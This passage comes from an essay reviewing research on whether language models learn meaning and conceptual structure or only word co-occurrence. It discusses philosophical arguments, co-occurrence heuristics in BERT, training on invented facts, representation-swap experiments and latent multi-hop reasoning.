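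Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots handle such requests far better, but this doesn't refute the argument, which applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback and often on pictures. The argument still covers most of the models that Christiansen and colleagues compared with Wikidata.

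### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, and that reference is an optional part of meaning. This view is called conceptual role theory. *Justice* has a meaning although there is no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although no such thing exists. Postage stamps made of glass or tracked entirely online would still be postage stamps, because people would still pay for them to have letters delivered. On this view, the octopus has some parts of the role of *coconut* but lacks others, such as what a coconut looks like.

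Piantadosi and Hill think that text can supply these roles because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of one of them. These arguments make learning concepts from text plausible, but they don't show that predicting words achieves it.

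On this view, a shared origin is not a defect, because human concepts are supposed to be the source of both the text and the knowledge base. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that only the relations between a system's internal states, not its training data, can determine which meanings it has. If they are right, we can't conclude that a model understands nothing just because it learned from the same articles that Wikidata's editors used.

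A match in distances is weak evidence for a match in roles. Piantadosi and Hill note that the symbol AND means logical conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. AND gives TRUE for one of the four combinations of inputs, and OR for three. The two words have very similar neighbours, so a text embedding and a knowledge base would probably both put them close together. The distances would then match without capturing the difference between AND and OR.

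Another objection is that relations between words may not connect the words to anything in particular. If someone swapped *left* and *right* throughout a large body of text, most relations between words would survive, so a system that had learned only those relations could have the two reversed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen. We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing might refer to him with the name in much the same way.

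It is debatable whether processing a community's text is enough to join it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's dependence on human writing connects its words to the world, but also means that a match with other human writing is not independent evidence.

### Structure and use

One can also object, without taking a position on meaning, that agreement in geometry doesn't show whether a model uses the structure. Sakata and colleagues' steering experiments support this objection, because relations between organisms were easy to read from Qwen3 14B but seldom worked for steering it.

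Training adjusts the vectors to improve predictions, so a defender of the geometric argument could reasonably argue that it wouldn't produce a useless structure. But the structure might help with some predictions and not others. An arrangement that helps a model guess which words follow *robin* doesn't necessarily help it infer that robins have whatever all birds have. Testing whether it does requires looking at the model's answers.

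### Three co-occurrence heuristics

In 2022, Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models rely on shortcuts when they complete factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of …". They considered three:

- *Exact match*: the model gives the object that completed the same sentence in its training text.
- *Pattern–object co-occurrence*: it gives the object that appears most often with the wording, whatever the subject.
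- *Subject–object co-occurrence*: it gives the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the wording.

Retraining the models on altered text would have been too expensive, so the researchers estimated the effects from existing data. They used a causal diagram to decide which variables to hold fixed for each shortcut, then compared similar cases. For example, the browser Safari appears in the same sentence as *Apple* 269 times and *Google* 256 times. The subject–object effect is how much more often a model picks the object that appears most often with the subject than the one that appears second most often. To distinguish the shortcut from knowing the right answer, they added sentences with other meanings, such as "Safari was sold to …" and "Paris is not the capital of …".

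The 32 models were all relatives of BERT. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Models | Exact match | Pattern–object | Subject–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2–6.3 | 3.1–8.2 | 14.0–16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

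Thus, if an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject, this made BERT-base 18.5 points more likely to choose it. A program that always gave the correct answer would have scored 0.2 on this measure, and untrained models scored less than 0.5. The effect varied greatly between relations. Across the 25 copies of BERT, it averaged 58 points for capitals and almost zero for occupations.

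These estimates assume that the diagram includes every common cause, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge cannot be tested. They also point out that relying on associations can be sensible. If the training text doesn't give Enrico Fermi's birthplace, for example, an Italian city is a good guess. But when the training text does state a fact, relying on associations instead is a sign of poor learning. A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of …" with *France* has learned that the two words are associated, but not how they are related.

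### Newer models and made-up facts

Elazar and colleagues' method requires the full training text, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. Later researchers have instead taught models new facts under controlled conditions.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained Llama 3 and Gemma on 20 pairs of made-up facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact in ten wordings, while the other only implied it. For example, an implicit passage might assign a colour to Copperton and to two other cities, then give the colour of Andoria's capital. The right city therefore appeared with *Andoria* no more often than the wrong ones did.

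| Model | Training text | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Combining two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Implied | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 100% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Implied | 97.5% | 100% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Plain | 100% | 53.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Implied | 95.0% | 98.8% | 81.2% |

The last column covers questions such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. After training on plain statements, the models could answer direct questions but had trouble using the facts in any other way. They were also about as likely to continue "The capital city of Andoria is not" with *Copperton* as when the *not* was left out. Elazar and colleagues found a similar failure in BERT. The larger Llama model did no better than the smaller one.

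The implied version worked much better, so a model doesn't need a high pair count to learn a relation. Some of the improvement might come from practice at choosing between candidates, since each passage mentions several cities. That could explain the multiple-choice scores but is a less convincing explanation for the gain in combining facts.

This experiment doesn't show that the models relied on co-occurrence for facts they already knew. Common facts appear in many forms in ordinary training text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this variety may be why models can reason with those facts.

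*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports evidence that models can move beyond co-occurrence during training. The models learned from speech addressed to children, with separate tokens for the surroundings and for the words spoken. Throughout training, the researchers measured how much a matching token in the surroundings helped the model predict the spoken word, and how well co-occurrence counts explained this benefit. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the counts helped explain the benefit at first but explained less as it grew. In LSTMs, an older design, the counts explained more and more, but the benefit stayed small.

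The researchers counted two tokens as co-occurring if they appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. This measure is coarse, and a finer one might explain some of the later improvement. The surroundings also consisted of tokens rather than real objects, so the result wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller.

### Wings and passengers

Airplanes generally have both wings and passengers, but only the wings are part of what it is to be an airplane. Psychologists call wings a *principled* property and passengers a *statistical* one. The distinction is a good test of reading (b), because *wing* and *passenger* could both be one edge away from *airplane* in a knowledge base.

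Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, asked 84 people to rate 208 statements about such properties from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the rating to 2.6. The same addition lowered the rating for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. The "because" ratings distinguished the two types of property even after the researchers controlled for prevalence, meaning how likely people thought an airplane was to have the property.

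The researchers then tested six small models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, by measuring the cosine similarity between each thing and its property. Principled properties were closer on average, but the difference largely disappeared after controlling for prevalence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same rating task as the people. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two types of property (p = 0.04), while GPT-4's did so clearly (p < 0.00001). Item-by-item correlations with the human judgements ranged from 0.21 for BERT to 0.28 for DistilBERT, and were 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

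Hu and colleagues conclude that the distinction can in principle be learned from language alone. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study used different methods for different models. It tested BERT with cosine similarity, which reduces two vectors to one number and might miss a distinction that BERT represents. For GPT-4, it tested the model's answers and didn't examine its geometry. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned the distinction from ordinary language, because its training text is unpublished and could include the psychology papers that describe the distinction, the earliest of which the study dates to 2006. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the study can't show how well current models do.

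The results for the small models are more directly relevant to comparisons with knowledge bases. In those models, nearness mostly reflected how common a property is, as one would also expect from co-occurrence.

### Changing a representation

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses part of its internal structure is to change that part and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, did this with questions about a made-up property, such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The procedure has four steps:

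1. Run the model on the question about birds and robins, where the answer should be yes.
2. Run it on the same question about birds and orchids, where the answer should be no.
3. Copy the part of the internal vector that is thought to record "B is a kind of A" from the second run into the first, leaving everything else alone.
4. Check whether the answer about robins changes to no.

To find the right part of the vector, the researchers trained a rotation on 3,000 questions and tested it on the remaining thousand or so. At the best layer and word position, the swap had the predicted effect 80–90% of the time in the four Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, about as often as the models answered the original questions correctly. As a check, they replaced *yes* and *no* with the arbitrary words *chart* and *view*. The swaps then worked less often, so the trained rotation probably wasn't just forcing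 the answers.

This is good evidence that the models use this structure. *Daxable* is an invented word, so the models couldn't have learned from counts that it goes with *robin*. They might still have learned from co-occurrence that robins are birds, so the experiment gives little evidence about where the structure came from.

The structure seems to combine category membership with similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the swaps on pairs where the two conflict. For *bird*, these include a bee, which is very similar but not a member, and a penguin, which is a less typical member. When they measured similarity from people's choices of the odd one out, the success rate fell from 80–85% to 63–67% on these pairs. When they measured it from text-based vectors, the rate fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. People also combine category membership with similarity, and are more willing to extend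 a property of birds to robins than to penguins, so this is no reason to deny that the models have the concept.

### Combining facts that rarely appear together

A model can also show that it uses what it has learned by drawing a conclusion that follows from its training text but isn't stated there. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example of asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, a word that is unlikely to appear near *Tesla* in the training text.

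A model that writes out its reasoning can recall the two facts one at a time. To test whether it can combine them internally, researchers make it answer immediately. The results vary a lot:

- *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two made-up facts, but could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models in its tests did little better than guessing. The ability only began to appear in the largest, which had 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage.
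- In *Recent LLMs*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 managed 31% and 7%.

The failure with two made-up facts seems to conflict with the 92.5% that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama 3 8B. The form of the training text might explain the difference, since their models also did badly after training on plain statements.

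Failing these tests doesn't show that a model lacks the facts, since many people who know both would need a moment to put them together. Passing is informative only if indirect associations can't produce the answer. They might in this case, because *Tesla* is associated with 86, and 86 with radon.

A paired question would help rule this out. Tesla was born in 1856, and element 56 is barium. If a model answers *radon* when asked about Tesla's age at death and *barium* when asked about the last two digits of his birth year, its answers depend on the relation as well as the name. An experimenter could then copy the internal signal for 56 into the run about Tesla's age and check whether the answer changes from radon to barium. Such a change would be strong evidence that the model uses the relation, even if it had learned every fact from Wikipedia.
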